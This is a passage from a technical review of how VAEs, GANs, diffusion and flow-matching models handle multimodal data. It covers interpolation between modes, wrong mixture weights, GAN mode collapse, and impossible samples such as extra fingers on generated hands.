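According to the bound for M modes, a generator that splits its mass evenly among the modes needs a slope of at least 35 to reach 80% precision if the empty space between modes has width 9. With the same slope and 25 modes at distance 27, the bound still allows a precision of about 41%. The trained GAN did far worse, so the geometry of the latent space cannot be the only reason for its failure.

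The generator's small size is a likely cause of the near-zero precision. It had two hidden layers of 20 units and roughly 520 parameters, about one sixty-fourth as many as the generator of Salmona and colleagues. A network this small may not be able to form 25 separate cells and place each one accurately. The trend with distance and number of modes supports the theory, but the near-zero precision is weak evidence about larger GANs.

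The two sets of GAN experiments also failed in different ways. Salmona and colleagues' GANs missed parts of the data but left the gap between modes clean, while Tanielian and colleagues' GANs covered the data well but produced many stray samples. The choice of loss probably affects which failure occurs.

### The thin band that a diffusion model leaves

Aithal and colleagues showed that diffusion models also interpolate between modes, which had not been apparent with far fewer samples. They trained a DDPM on 50,000 points from their mixture with equally weighted modes at 1, 2 and 3, and plotted 100 million generated samples on a logarithmic scale. Samples appear between each pair of neighbouring modes and become rarer with distance from the modes.

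Chance cannot explain the band. Aithal and colleagues count a sample as a hallucination if it lies more than six standard deviations from every mode, and only 0.2 such samples are expected in 100 million draws from the true distribution.

Plotted side by side, the true score jumps between modes and the learned score is smoother, most visibly in the 20 least noisy steps. Running the same reverse process with the true score produced no interpolation. Finding no interpolated samples among N rules out only rates above about 3/N, so a run of 100,000 samples would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.003%. The result still suggests that the learned score caused the band of interpolated samples, since the noise schedule and number of steps were the same.

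That schedule has the usual 1,000 steps, but its noise variance per step rises from 0.001 to 0.2, ten times the usual values. Given the scale of the data, two neighbouring modes merge after about 42 steps of noising, compared with 145 under the usual schedule. The sampler therefore runs for more than 950 steps while the modes are merged into a single hump, and has only about 40 left to separate them.

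This makes the smoothing in the last 20 steps more important than it may seem. With 20 steps left, the modes have only just separated, and the score's slope at the midpoint is about 3 in units of a noisy mode's width. By the earlier calculation with a capped slope, a network whose score got no steeper after this point would leave 0.08% to 0.9% of samples in the gap. The learned score does keep steepening, and DDPM adds fresh noise, so the true rate was probably lower.

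#### Neighbours only

In two dimensions, Aithal and colleagues trained on 100,000 points from 25 Gaussians arranged in a square grid. Stray samples appeared along the lines between nearest neighbours but not along the diagonals.

A network that takes the two coordinates as separate inputs might tend to make errors along the axes. Rotating the grid into a diamond tested this, because the horizontal lines then joined diagonal neighbours. No interpolation appeared along those lines, so the stray samples follow the arrangement of the modes and not the coordinate axes. The rectangle argument of Ashiq and colleagues gives a reason for this, except near the centre of each grid square.

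#### Data, distance and steps

Aithal and colleagues varied the training set from 25,000 to 500,000 points and found less interpolation with more data, describing the rate as inversely proportional to the size of the training set. However, all their runs lasted 10,000 passes over the data with batches of 10,000 points, so the model trained on the largest set also got about 20 times as many updates as the one trained on the smallest. The experiment cannot separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

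The effect of distance is easier to isolate because two gaps can be compared within one model. With the third mode moved from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed in the widened gap than in the gap between 1 and 2. A mixture with four modes at 1, 2, 4 and 5 showed the same pattern.

More steps also reduced interpolation. Experiments with variational diffusion models, a related family trained in both discrete-time and continuous-time versions, confirmed this. These models still interpolated, but much less, especially with more training data. If the true score produces no stray samples with 1,000 steps, the benefit of more steps probably comes from how the sampler responds to an imperfect score.

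#### What the paths look like

At each step, a diffusion model's noise prediction gives an estimate of the final clean sample. For ordinary samples, this estimate barely changes near the end of sampling. For interpolated samples it keeps changing, as expected for a path still near the midpoint between modes. Aithal and colleagues used the variance of the estimate over the last 15 steps to filter samples from the three-mode mixture, which removed 95% of the interpolated samples and kept 98% of the others.

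When strays are rare, the filter discards mostly good samples. If one sample in 1,000 is a stray, it discards about 21 good samples for every stray it catches.

Low interpolation rates matter more when a model trains on its own output. Aithal and colleagues trained a DDPM on the 25-mode grid, drew 100,000 samples, trained a new model on those, and repeated the process. The share of interpolated samples grew with each generation, and by the twentieth the 25 modes had almost merged into one.

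### Why the earlier histogram looked clean

Salmona and colleagues found no visible interpolation in a score-based model in 2022, but Aithal and colleagues found it in a DDPM in 2024. The data can't explain the difference, because neighbouring modes are equally well separated in the two mixtures and both groups trained on 50,000 points.

The number of samples and the scale of the plot can explain it. Suppose 0.1% of the samples lie in the gap of ν and the histogram contains 20,000 samples, the number Salmona and colleagues used for their image experiments. With bars 0.2 wide, the tallest bars hold about 800 samples each, while the 50 bars between −5 and 5 share 20 samples and would be too short to notice on a linear scale. With 100 million samples, the same rate would put 100,000 samples in the gap, and a logarithmic scale would make them visible.

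The samplers differed too. Annealed Langevin dynamics takes 100 noisy steps at each noise level, which gives a stray sample many chances to reach a mode. The 2022 result is therefore best read as an upper limit on the score-based model's interpolation rate. The model interpolated much less than a VAE or GAN of the same size, but the histogram could not show that the rate was zero.

### One network, two samplers

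If a smooth score were the only cause of interpolation, all accurate samplers using the same network should produce about the same number of samples between modes. Ashiq and colleagues tested this on 25 Gaussians in a square grid, with neighbouring modes 2 apart, or 100 times their standard deviation of 0.02. They trained one small network on 100,000 points, then drew 100,000 samples with 1,000-step DDPM and another 100,000 with 50-step DDIM.

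A sample counts as interpolated if it lies more than five standard deviations from every mode but within five standard deviations of a line joining two modes. This threshold suits the sample size, because among 100,000 draws from the true distribution in two dimensions, about 0.4 would be expected to fall that far from their mode, compared with about 34 at a threshold of four.

By this count, 7.8% of DDIM samples and 0.5% of DDPM samples were interpolated. Fewer than 0.01% of samples were far from every mode and every line.

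The criterion counts a sample six standard deviations from a mode as interpolated, even though in a grid this sparse the sample looks as if it belongs to that mode. A model that made every mode 1.5 times too wide would put about 0.4% of its samples past the threshold, close to DDPM's entire rate of interpolated samples.

Ashiq and colleagues largely answer this worry with a breakdown of which paths came near a midpoint in the last steps of sampling. They counted a path as near if its distance from the midpoint was within 0.35 of the spacing between the modes, which put it at least 15 standard deviations from either mode.

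| | DDIM | DDPM |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that come near a midpoint late in sampling | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Share of those paths that end between modes | 73.5% | 10.3% |
| Share of all other paths that end between modes | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| All samples that end between modes | 7.8% | 0.5% |

Most of the interpolated samples from both samplers had been near a midpoint during sampling, so they were not just the tails of modes that came out too wide. The table also shows that DDIM brings more than twice as many paths near a midpoint as DDPM does, and leaves a much larger share of them there. The larger share left there accounts for more of the difference in interpolation rates. If DDIM left only the same share as DDPM, its rate would fall from 7.8% to about 1.6%. If it instead brought only as many paths near a midpoint as DDPM, its rate would fall to about 3.7%.

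DDIM took 50 steps and DDPM took 1,000, which could explain why DDIM interpolated more. Ashiq and colleagues reject this explanation because DDIM still interpolated more when they gave it more steps. But their further tests suggest that skipping steps does contribute, since the difference grew when they trained with more noise levels. They attribute this to DDIM becoming too coarse an approximation of the continuous process.

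The smoothness of the learned score cannot fully explain mode interpolation, because two samplers using the same learned score interpolated at rates that differed by a factor of about 15. Smoothness is still part of the explanation, because neither sampler interpolates with the exact score.

The two studies of 25-mode grids disagree about how the distance between modes affects interpolation. Ashiq and colleagues found that interpolation rates stayed roughly stable when they changed the spacing of the whole grid, and DDPM still interpolated in 0.5% of samples with modes 100 standard deviations apart. Aithal and colleagues found much less interpolation when they widened one gap inside a mixture. Both results may be right if a network smooths over a distance set by the overall scale of the data. It would then interpolate little across a gap that is wide compared with its neighbours, but would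 still interpolate on a uniformly stretched grid.

### Flow matching

Many recent image models use flow matching, which is closely related to deterministic diffusion. Each training step draws a Gaussian point z and a data point x₁, picks a point (1 − t)z + t·x₁ on the line between them, and teaches a network to predict the velocity x₁ − z. To generate a sample, the model starts from noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted velocity to t = 1.

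Many such lines to different modes pass through the same point, and the best single prediction there is their average. *Training-Free Refinement of Flow Matching with Divergence-based Sampling* (2026) argues that this average can point into the low-density region between modes, no matter how well the network is trained.

The running example shows when this matters. At t = 0 the best velocity at a point x is −x, which points to zero, the middle of the gap. A sampler that takes a single step puts every sample exactly at zero, even with a perfect network. For m = 10 and two equal steps, a sample that starts at z ends at

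z/2 + 5 · tanh(5z)

so nearly all samples land around −5 and +5, halfway between the midpoint and a mode. With many small steps the problem disappears, because the exact velocity field carries Gaussian noise to the data distribution. The averaging is therefore a fault of samplers that take few steps, and not an error in the velocity field itself.

A trained network also introduces errors. *Towards Faster Language Model Inference Using Mixture-of-Experts Flow Matching* (2026) compares standard flow matching with a version that combines several expert networks, on a two-dimensional grid of modes and a pair of half-moons. The combined version recovered disconnected and curved modes more accurately.

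When flow matching uses Gaussian noise and straight-line paths, the velocity at any point is a linear combination of the point and the score there, so flow matching is the deterministic diffusion process on a different schedule. The comparison by Ashiq and colleagues therefore suggests that a flow-matching model will leave more samples between modes than a stochastic sampler with the same learned field. Counting the samples between modes on their 25-mode grid would test this directly.

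## Experiments on digits, shapes and higher-dimensional mixtures

A 28 × 28-pixel image is a point in 784 dimensions, where no plot can show a full distribution. Projecting the images onto a line or sorting them with a classifier can hide errors that would be obvious for ν.

### What changes in 784 dimensions

Salmona and colleagues built an image version of ν from the MNIST handwritten digits. They took one image of a 3 and one of a 7 and made 10,000 noisy copies of each by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to every pixel. With the two originals, this gave 20,002 training images from an equal mixture of two Gaussians.

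Every pixel in which the two digits differ adds to the distance between the modes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3 and a 7 are typically about 10 apart, or nearly 70 standard deviations of the noise, whereas the centres of ν at m = 10 are 20 standard deviations apart. A generator would need a slope above 10²⁰⁰ to fit the image mixture exactly.

The slope needed to keep the gap nearly empty is much smaller. By the bound for generators, a slope of about 200 (400 for ν) can leave as little as 1% of the samples in the middle half of the gap, because this bound depends on the distance between the modes and not on their width. Inside each mode, however, the generator's slope should be only 0.15, so its steep strip must be more than 1,000 times as steep as its surroundings.

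The gap is also harder to see because a projection keeps only one of the 784 directions. A model that added three times too much noise in the other 783 would produce the same histogram as a perfect one. Measuring each sample's distance from the clean digit would be a stricter check. In 784 dimensions, nearly every copy with this much noise lies about 4.2 from its original, give or take 0.1, so samples at other distances would reveal a badly shaped mode.

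The weights are easier to measure in this mixture than in ordinary handwriting. A good noisy 3 projects to within a few tenths of the clean 3, so we can identify its mode by which side of the midpoint it falls on. Ordinary handwriting has no such dividing point, so the measured weights depend on a classifier. Salmona and colleagues used one that was right on 98% of held-out digits and drew 20,000 samples from each model. With that many samples, the standard error of a 50% weight is only 0.35 percentage points, but the classifier's mistakes could shift the weight by up to 2 points if they all went the same way.

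### One 3 and one 7

The three models were again close in size, with about 1.7 million parameters each in the VAE's decoder and the GAN's generator and 1.6 million in the score network. The VAE and the GAN used 784-dimensional latent vectors, matching the dimension of the data. The score-based model used the same sampler as in the one-dimensional experiments.

The VAE placed samples between the modes, as it had in one dimension, while the GAN left the gap empty. Neither reproduced the pixel noise. For the VAE, this may depend on how the decoder's Gaussian output noise is set, because encoding pixel noise that the output noise already covers does not improve the training objective.

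The score-based model kept the gap between the two modes clear and gave both roughly the right bell shape, but it got their proportions wrong, more visibly than in one dimension. Salmona and colleagues call this a well-known shortcoming of score-based models, citing Wenliang and Kanagawa's 2020 paper on the blindness of score matching, but they do not test what caused it here.

### Every 3 and every 7

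Salmona and colleagues next trained on all the 3s and 7s in MNIST, without added noise. Pixel-by-pixel distance compares handwritten digits poorly, because a 7 can be farther from a copy of itself shifted by a few pixels than from a different digit. So they trained an autoencoder on 700,000 pairs of digits to make distances between its 50-number codes match the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much ink must move and how far. They then projected the codes onto the line through the average 3 and the average 7.

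Even the real digits did not form two distinct peaks on this line, so the dataset is a milder test of multimodality, and all three models did better on it. The VAE still interpolated, the GAN avoided the gap but produced too narrow a range of shapes, and the score-based model recovered the overall structure but got the proportions wrong. MNIST has 6,131 training images of a 3 and 6,265 of a 7, so the correct split is almost even.

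The fault persisted even though the score network for this dataset had 6.1 million parameters, nearly four times as many as the one for the noisy copies. The comparison is weak because the data also changed. In their appendix, Salmona and colleagues announce a study of whether the score network's size affects the imbalance, but they report no results from it there.

### Accurate weights in ten and twelve dimensions

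Dennehy and colleagues found that a diffusion model can reproduce the mixture weights correctly, but their ten-dimensional experiment showed that a badly chosen noise schedule can make them wrong even when the score is exact. They took two common schedules, linear and squared-cosine, and compressed the period when the score is sensitive to the weights. Compressing it by a factor v leaves 1/v as many steps in that period.

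For modes nine standard deviations apart under the linear schedule, the noisy centres lie between ±2 and ±0.5 for roughly 26 of the 100 steps. A tenfold compression leaves two or three steps for dividing the samples between the modes.

A further experiment repeated the test on handwritten 1s and 8s. An autoencoder first compressed each image into 12 numbers, and the diffusion model learned the distribution of these codes. With a true weight of 0.4 and the ordinary linear schedule, the generated weight had a relative error of 1%, or 0.4 percentage points. With fewer than about 15,000 samples, a match this close could be due to chance.

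They then kept the trained network and changed only the sampling schedule, which cut the sensitivity index (their measure of how strongly the loss responds to the weight) by a factor of ten. The relative error rose to 31%, equivalent to an absolute error of 12 percentage points. The digits looked about as good as before, so a user judging by eye would have no reason to prefer either set of samples.

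The index for the digits is less certain than the errors. The true score of the handwritten codes has no known formula, so Dennehy and colleagues trained separate networks on mixtures with weights from 0.2 to 0.8 and measured how much their scores differed. The resulting index for the digits was about five times that of the Gaussians. But even two networks trained on the same mixture would differ a little, and this training error may have inflated the index.

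### Which difference explains the disagreement?

| Experiment | Score | Noise | Steps per sample | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmona and colleagues, noisy copies of a 3 and a 7 | Trained, 784 dimensions | Added without shrinking the data, ten levels down to 0.01 | 1,000 | Clearly wrong |
| Salmona and colleagues, all 3s and 7s | Trained, 784 dimensions | Same | 1,000 | Wrong |
| Dennehy and colleagues, two Gaussians | Exact, 10 dimensions | Variance-preserving, ends close to pure noise | 100 | Worse as the schedule rushes the sensitive window |
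| Dennehy and colleagues, 1s and 8s | Trained, 12 dimensions | Same | 100 | 1% error, or 31% with a rushed schedule |

The number of steps cannot explain the disagreement, because the model with the wrong weights used ten times as many. Annealed Langevin dynamics does not inherently produce wrong weights either, since Song and Ermon used it to recover weights of 1/5 and 4/5 with exact scores and enough noise.

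The highest noise level is the most likely cause. The linear schedule of Dennehy and colleagues ends with the data shrunk to 0.7% of their size, which is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 150 to the original data. Any two modes in these experiments merge long before that. Salmona and colleagues do not state their highest noise level. If it was 1 here too, a 3 and a 7 were still about ten standard deviations apart at that level, and the score did not reveal their weights at any level.

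The earlier formula for the efficiency of score matching implies that, with each centre five standard deviations from the midpoint, score matching needs roughly 500,000 times as many examples as simple counting to estimate the weight. In 100 passes over the data, the network saw about 200,000 noisy images at the highest noise level. Score matching would get less information about the weight from all of these images than counting would get from one.

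This would also explain why the imbalance was more visible in images than in one dimension. In one dimension, ν is symmetric around zero, which favours an equal split between the modes even when the score contains no information about their weights. Images of a 3 and a 7 have no such symmetry, and random starting images are usually closer to one particular digit.

Several other differences remain untested. The digit codes had 12 dimensions instead of 784, the networks and training times differed, and compression may have brought the modes closer together. Klinger and colleagues' analysis suggests that training can also fail, because a network trained only at low noise keeps whatever weight its initialisation implies. A direct test would rerun the 3-and-7 experiment with the same network and sampler but a highest noise level of 10 or more. If the weights came out even, the choice of noise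 levels would have caused the error.

### GANs when the classes are unequal

Most of these mixtures gave their modes equal weights, but real datasets rarely do, and researchers noticed early that GANs tend to lose the small modes first. *No Modes left behind* (Sharma and Namboodiri, 2018) attributes this to the lack of a penalty for missing a mode. The generator's updates follow the discriminator's gradient at the generated samples, and near a large mode this gradient points toward that mode.

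A GAN's objective resembles KL(model ‖ data), which gives the model little incentive to keep a rare mode. Dropping a mode of weight p adds log(1/(1 − p)) to this divergence, which is 0.69 for a mode with half of the data and 0.0001 for a mode with 0.01% of the data.

To recover lost modes, Sharma and Namboodiri added an encoder that maps each real example to a latent value. If the generator has lost the example's mode, it turns that latent value into a sample from a nearby larger mode. A penalty on the discriminator then creates a slope from this sample towards the real example, which pushes the generator in that direction. On two-dimensional toy data, the standard objective consistently lost a few modes, while their method captured almost all of them. On surveillance camera frames, nearly all of which show the same background, the standard GAN collapsed to a single mode.

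*Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dieng, Ruiz and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper in this line of work to test unequal classes systematically, using ten versions of MNIST. The first version has 5,000 images of each digit. Each later version cuts one more digit to five images, until only one digit still has 5,000. Dieng (2020) describes the test in full in *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling*.

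Dieng trained four GANs on every version. DCGAN is a standard convolutional GAN from 2015. VEEGAN and PacGAN are modifications meant to prevent mode collapse; PacGAN's discriminator classifies several samples together. The fourth, PresGAN, was Dieng's own. It adds learned Gaussian noise to the generator's output and the same amount to the real images, and its objective rewards high entropy, meaning widely spread samples.

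DCGAN, VEEGAN and PacGAN lost more digits as the imbalance grew. PresGAN kept all ten throughout.

The count of surviving digits is a fragile measure, however. A digit counts as captured if the classifier assigns it at least one sample, and in Dieng's tests on the balanced digits each model produced 10,000 samples. In the version with one rare digit, that digit makes up 0.011% of the training images, so a perfect model would produce about one image of it in 10,000 samples and would miss it a third of the time. With five rare digits, a perfect model would capture 9.3 digits on average. A perfect score on every version could mean that PresGAN generates rare digits more often than they appear in the data, which an entropy reward encourages. The count can also err the other way, because one misclassified image is enough to mark a lost digit as captured. The evidence that models lose digits is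 strongest in the versions with eight or nine rare digits, where a perfect model would produce five to ten images of each rare digit.

Dieng's results on ordinary, balanced MNIST are at least as informative about mode weights. All four GANs captured all ten digits, but the KL divergence between the digit frequencies of real and generated images varied greatly from one GAN to another.

| Model | Digits captured, balanced MNIST | KL of digit frequencies | Modes captured out of 1,000, Stacked MNIST |
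|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 10 | 0.90 | 392 |
| VEEGAN | 10 | 0.52 | 762 |
| PacGAN | 10 | 0.44 | 992 |
| PresGAN without the entropy reward | 10 | 0.05 | 418 |
| PresGAN | 10 | 0.003 | 999.6 |

A model would have a divergence of 0.90 from equal frequencies if five digits each made up 19% of its samples and the other five each made up less than 1%. GANs can therefore get mode weights badly wrong even when the data are balanced and no mode is missing.

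The last column comes from Stacked MNIST, which combines three random digits as the colour channels of one image and so has 1,000 modes. The results separate the effects of PresGAN's added noise and its entropy reward. With the noise alone, PresGAN cut the error in the digit frequencies from 0.90 to 0.05 but captured barely more modes than DCGAN. With the reward as well, it captured almost all of them. When Dieng raised the reward fifty-fold, the count fell to 907.

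These experiments used small GANs from the late 2010s, whose results depend strongly on tuning. Dieng and colleagues note that a standard GAN can fit their ring of ten Gaussians perfectly with the right settings, and that they chose settings under which it missed four of them. The imbalanced series also covers only GANs. Training a VAE or a diffusion model on it would show whether five images are enough for a model penalized for missing them.

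### Two squares in one picture

The doubtful samples in the digit experiments were shapes halfway between digits, but diffusion models also generate images in which every part looks right and only the combination is impossible. Aithal and colleagues designed the Simple Shapes dataset to study such images. Each 64 × 64 black-and-white image is divided into three unmarked columns. The first contains a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with probability one half, so no training image contains the same shape twice.

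About 5% of the samples from a DDPM trained on these images contained two copies of one shape, for instance a square at the top of the column and another at the bottom. Averaging the pixels of an image with a high square and one with a low square would give two grey squares, but the model generated two solid ones, so this is not interpolation between pixels.

Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. They recorded activations in the U-Net's bottleneck, its narrowest layer, and plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar points close together. Images with a square high in the image formed one region, and those with a square low in the image formed another. Images with two squares lay between these regions.

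The t-SNE map fits this explanation but is not strong evidence for it. t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours but distorts larger distances, so a point between two groups on the map may not lie between them in the network's activations. An image with both squares also shares features with both groups, so it would probably appear between them however it was generated. A more direct test would be to move the bottleneck activations from one group towards the other during sampling and check whether a second square appears.

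As in the Gaussian mixtures, the estimate of the final image kept changing for longer in the impossible samples than in the others. But the useful signal came much earlier, between steps 850 and 700 in the countdown from 1,000 to a clean image. At that stage, under the usual linear schedule, less than 1% of the variance in the noisy image comes from the data. The model therefore determines the number and position of the shapes at high noise, when a sample should in theory settle into a mode, and not in the last 20 steps, which matter in the one-dimensional mixture.

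A filter based on this signal removed 95% of the impossible images and kept 95% of the good ones. If 5% of 7,500 generated images were impossible, the filter would remove about 356 of those 375 images and about as many good ones, reducing the share of impossible images to roughly 0.3%.

### Images assembled from parts

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation for such images in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*. They argue that the network removes noise from each part of an image using mainly information from that part, so the parts come out well formed but nothing ensures that they fit together. They developed the idea to explain why image models produce convincing letters in meaningless order, and they name mode interpolation as the competing explanation.

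Their simplest test uses rows of 8 or 16 parentheses in which the number of left parentheses is always even. They trained a U-Net with attention layers, which let distant parts of the image influence one another, and used a character-recognition program to read its samples. The network soon drew clear parentheses, but half of its rows broke the rule, as they would if it had picked each symbol by a coin toss. With 16 symbols it never did better. With 8 symbols it eventually memorised the training rows, but about a quarter of its samples were still wrong.

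The best possible denoiser shows why this rule is so hard to learn. Write each symbol as +1 or −1, and let t_j be the best guess for symbol j from its own noisy pixels alone, a number between −1 and 1. With the rule, the best guess for symbol i becomes

(t_i + P_i) / (1 + t_i · P_i), where P_i is the product of all the other t_j

A network that ignores the rule outputs just t_i. If every guess is half certain, P_i is 0.008 for rows of 8 and 0.00003 for rows of 16. The rule matters only when all the other symbols are nearly clear and symbol i is not, which rarely happens because all symbols receive the same amount of noise. Leaving the rule out therefore adds very little to the loss. Lu and colleagues analyse a two-layer network on the same problem and find that it learns each symbol separately, and so samples valid and invalid rows alike.

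#### Sums of digits

Their other test puts four MNIST digits in the corners of an image so that the top two have the same sum as the bottom two. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 satisfy this rule, and Lu and colleagues held 200 of those out of training. By the end of training, 20.6% of the U-Net's samples obeyed the rule, compared with about 90% for a diffusion transformer (DiT), a network built entirely from attention layers. Fewer than 0.5% of the samples from either network showed a held-out combination.

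A model that had learned the rule would have produced held-back combinations in about 30% of its valid samples, so the transformer's 90% reflects memorised combinations. Four digits chosen independently would satisfy the rule 6.7% of the time and form a held-back combination 2% of the time. The U-Net satisfied the rule more often than this and produced held-back combinations less often, so it was not choosing its digits independently either, and it seems to have partly memorised the training set.

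Lu and colleagues measure how local a network is by computing how strongly its output in one corner of the image responds to each input pixel. The local dependency ratio is the share of the total squared response that comes from pixels in the same corner. If all four corners mattered equally, it would be 0.25. The U-Net's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's ratio also started high, then fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps as its accuracy rose.

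A high ratio is a fault only at noise levels where the other corners still carry useful information. At low noise, the digit in a corner is already legible, so even the ideal denoiser relies mostly on that corner. The right comparison would therefore be the ideal denoiser's ratio.

Lu and colleagues argue that a network treats symbols as unrelated because any two of them are statistically independent. This is exactly true of the parentheses but not of the sums, where a 9 in the top left corner appears with a 9 in the bottom left in ten combinations and with a 0 in only one. The U-Net made little use of these correlations, so pairwise independence cannot be the only reason for its local behaviour.

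#### Are the two explanations rivals?

Some results fit only one of the two accounts. Local generation cannot explain the band of samples between modes at 1, 2 and 3, because each sample is a single number with no parts. It also cannot explain the stray samples on the square grid of 25 modes, because the two coordinates are independent there. Mode interpolation in pixel space cannot produce rows of crisp parentheses that break a rule, because a point between two valid rows contains blurred symbols.

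The rotated grid of Aithal and colleagues also happens to test local generation. The grid forms a diamond, so a mode's horizontal position limits its vertical position, much as in the rule for parentheses. A network that handled the coordinates separately would put many samples in the centres of the grid squares, halfway between horizontal neighbours, but none appeared there. This agrees with the view that networks miss a rule mainly when it links many parts at once, because here there are only two coordinates and each is a strong clue to the other.

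The doubled shapes in Simple Shapes could come from interpolation or from the network failing to coordinate different places in a column. As a rough model, suppose that a square can appear in only two places in its column, top or bottom, each with probability 25%. If the network filled the two places independently, 6% of the columns would hold two squares, and about 18% of the images would have a doubled shape. Under this model, the observed rate of 5% would mean that the network coordinates the two places most of the time. Independent filling would also leave 56% of the columns empty instead of 50%, while interpolation between high and low squares gives no reason to expect extra empty columns. Counting the empty columns in the generated images would help separate the two explanations.

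## Observations of models trained on photographs

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so researchers cannot know the density at a generated image or the true weights of the modes. They find impossible samples by checking, by eye or with a counting program, a rule that every training image obeys, such as five fingers on each hand. They find wrong weights by using a classifier to label a visible attribute in training and generated images, then comparing each label's share in the two sets. These labels may not correspond to modes, because men and women in a set of portraits, for example, may form two separate regions or two ends of one broad region.

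The classifier also makes mistakes. If it recognises a share a of the images that have the attribute and wrongly reports it in a share b of the others, it measures a true weight w as aw + b(1 − w). *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reports that blond men make up 0.86% of the CelebA faces. A classifier with a = 0.95 and b = 0.01 would report 1.8%, and it would still report 1.0% for a model that never generated blond men. Running the same classifier on the training set corrects for this only if its error rates are the same on generated images.

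### Counting fingers

Aithal and colleagues looked for mode interpolation in a diffusion model trained on photographs of hands. They used 5,000 images, scaled to 128 × 128 pixels, from a dataset of 190 people opening and closing their fingers in front of a white background. Some of the generated hands lacked a finger, and others had six to eight fingers.

Of 130 manually labelled images of hands generated by the model, 88 showed five fingers and 40 showed the wrong number. That is an error rate of nearly a third, but the labels were meant for testing a filter, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often the model fails. The hands in the training photographs were large and fully visible, so the errors cannot be explained entirely by hands being small or partly hidden, a common explanation for bad hands in models trained on web photographs.

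Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, used trained networks instead of people to count fingers in generated images. They collected 5,050 photographs of hands with exactly five fingers and fine-tuned a diffusion model on them. One network decides whether a generated hand is clear enough to count, and a second finds the fingertips. Three people checked 500 images and agreed with the first network on over 96% of them and with the second on over 99%.

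The table gives their results for several samplers, averaged over three runs of 5,050 images each. The last column is the number of wrong counts divided by the number of countable images.

| Sampler | Steps | Wrong count, share of all images | Too poor to count | Wrong count, share of countable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, first-order (DDIM) | 25 | 13.0% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| | 50 | 13.9% | 12.5% | 15.8% |
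| | 100 | 14.6% | 10.6% | 16.3% |
| Deterministic, second-order | 25 | 14.5% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| | 50 | 16.0% | 7.2% | 17.2% |
| | 100 | 15.4% | 8.9% | 16.9% |
| DDPM | 1,000 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that extra steps tend to make finger counts worse, but the last column suggests a more mundane explanation. With few steps, many hands are too deformed to count, and some of these would have had the wrong number of fingers. With more steps, these hands become clear enough to count, so their errors are included. Among countable hands, the first-order sampler's error rate rises only from 15.8% to 16.3%, a change that a filter with 96% accuracy could easily cause. DDPM's advantage is too large to explain this way.

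Extra steps did help on simpler images. Fu and colleagues also built one dataset of white triangles, squares and pentagons and another of rendered mugs, apples and clocks, with at most one object of each kind per image. Going from 25 to 100 first-order steps lowered the error rate from 3.5% to 2.3% on the shapes and from 10.0% to 8.9% on the rendered objects. DDPM reached 0.6% on the shapes and 5.0% on the rendered objects.

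FID does not capture these errors. When the first-order sampler went from 25 to 100 steps on the hand dataset, its FID improved from 29.9 to 25.2, but the share of hands with the wrong number of fingers grew. FID did closely track the share of deformed hands. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in 5,050 hands from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large text-to-image model, so it is not limited to a small model trained on a few thousand photographs.

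### Do extra fingers lie between modes?

Aithal and colleagues call interpolation a "potential hypothesis" for the extra fingers on generated hands, by analogy with the doubled squares in their Simple Shapes images. If a finger is in different positions in two training images, a blend of the two could show it in both places.

The hand dataset gives reason to doubt the mode interpolation explanation. People who open and close their fingers pass through every pose in between, and each of those poses is a valid hand. Two finger positions may therefore belong to one connected region, with no gap between them for a sample to fall into. The 5,000 images may cover the poses so thinly that the network learns separate modes anyway, but nobody has measured this.

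Aithal and colleagues' filter for unstable predictions also detected 80% of the bad hands while keeping 81% of the good ones. But any cause of uncertainty about the number of fingers would make a network's predictions unstable, so this result does not show that mode interpolation produced the bad hands.

The gap between samplers is better evidence, because theory predicts it. Ashiq and colleagues argue that fresh noise frees samples stuck between modes, and they cite Fu and colleagues' results as support. But the gap varies widely. On Ashiq and colleagues' grid of 25 Gaussians, the deterministic sampler made about 15 times as many errors as DDPM. The ratio is 3.6 on Fu and colleagues' shapes at 100 steps, and about 1.5 on hands whose fingers can be counted. If the mechanism is the same, it seems to explain only a small part of the finger errors.

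The rival explanation, a failure to coordinate the parts of the image, accounts for missing and extra fingers equally well. A result from Fu and colleagues also supports it. They trained a model to generate each photograph together with a mask, an outline of the hand that shows the same global structure much more simply. With 100 first-order steps, the share of wrong finger counts fell from 14.6% to 10.5% and the share of deformed hands from 10.6% to 2.3%, although FID rose from 25.2 to 34.7.

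Interpolation remains a possible explanation, since a mask may also help the network tell different poses apart. On balance, extra fingers are good evidence that diffusion models break global rules but weak evidence that the samples with extra fingers lie between modes.

### The same idea in video

A video model can break physical rules as well as anatomical ones. In *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from Aithal and colleagues' definition of a hallucination, but acknowledge that it relies on the true density, which is unknown for video. They therefore split impossible videos by the density the model assigns them.

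The first kind of sample also has low density under the model. For example, a ball jumps from one place to another, although the model assigns higher density to continuous motion. Mode interpolation is one way to produce such a sample. The second kind, such as a ball that bounces higher each time without any added energy, has high density under the model. In this case the sampler works correctly, but the model has learned the wrong distribution.

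This split allows a rough test, because steering the sampler towards the model's own dense regions should repair only the first kind of error. Zheng and colleagues compared samplers on Physics-IQ, a benchmark that scores generated videos out of 100 by comparing them with footage of real physical events. An existing method that steers this way raised one video model's score from 26.3 to 27.9 and another's from 20.9 to 23.0. Their own sampler, which adds guidance from an outside model of physics, reached 28.4 and 23.8.

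Most of the shortfall remained after both kinds of repair. The remaining errors may not all be of the second kind, because the steering is imperfect. Density is also an unreliable guide in so many dimensions, where a bland, blurry video can have a higher density than a sharp, realistic one.

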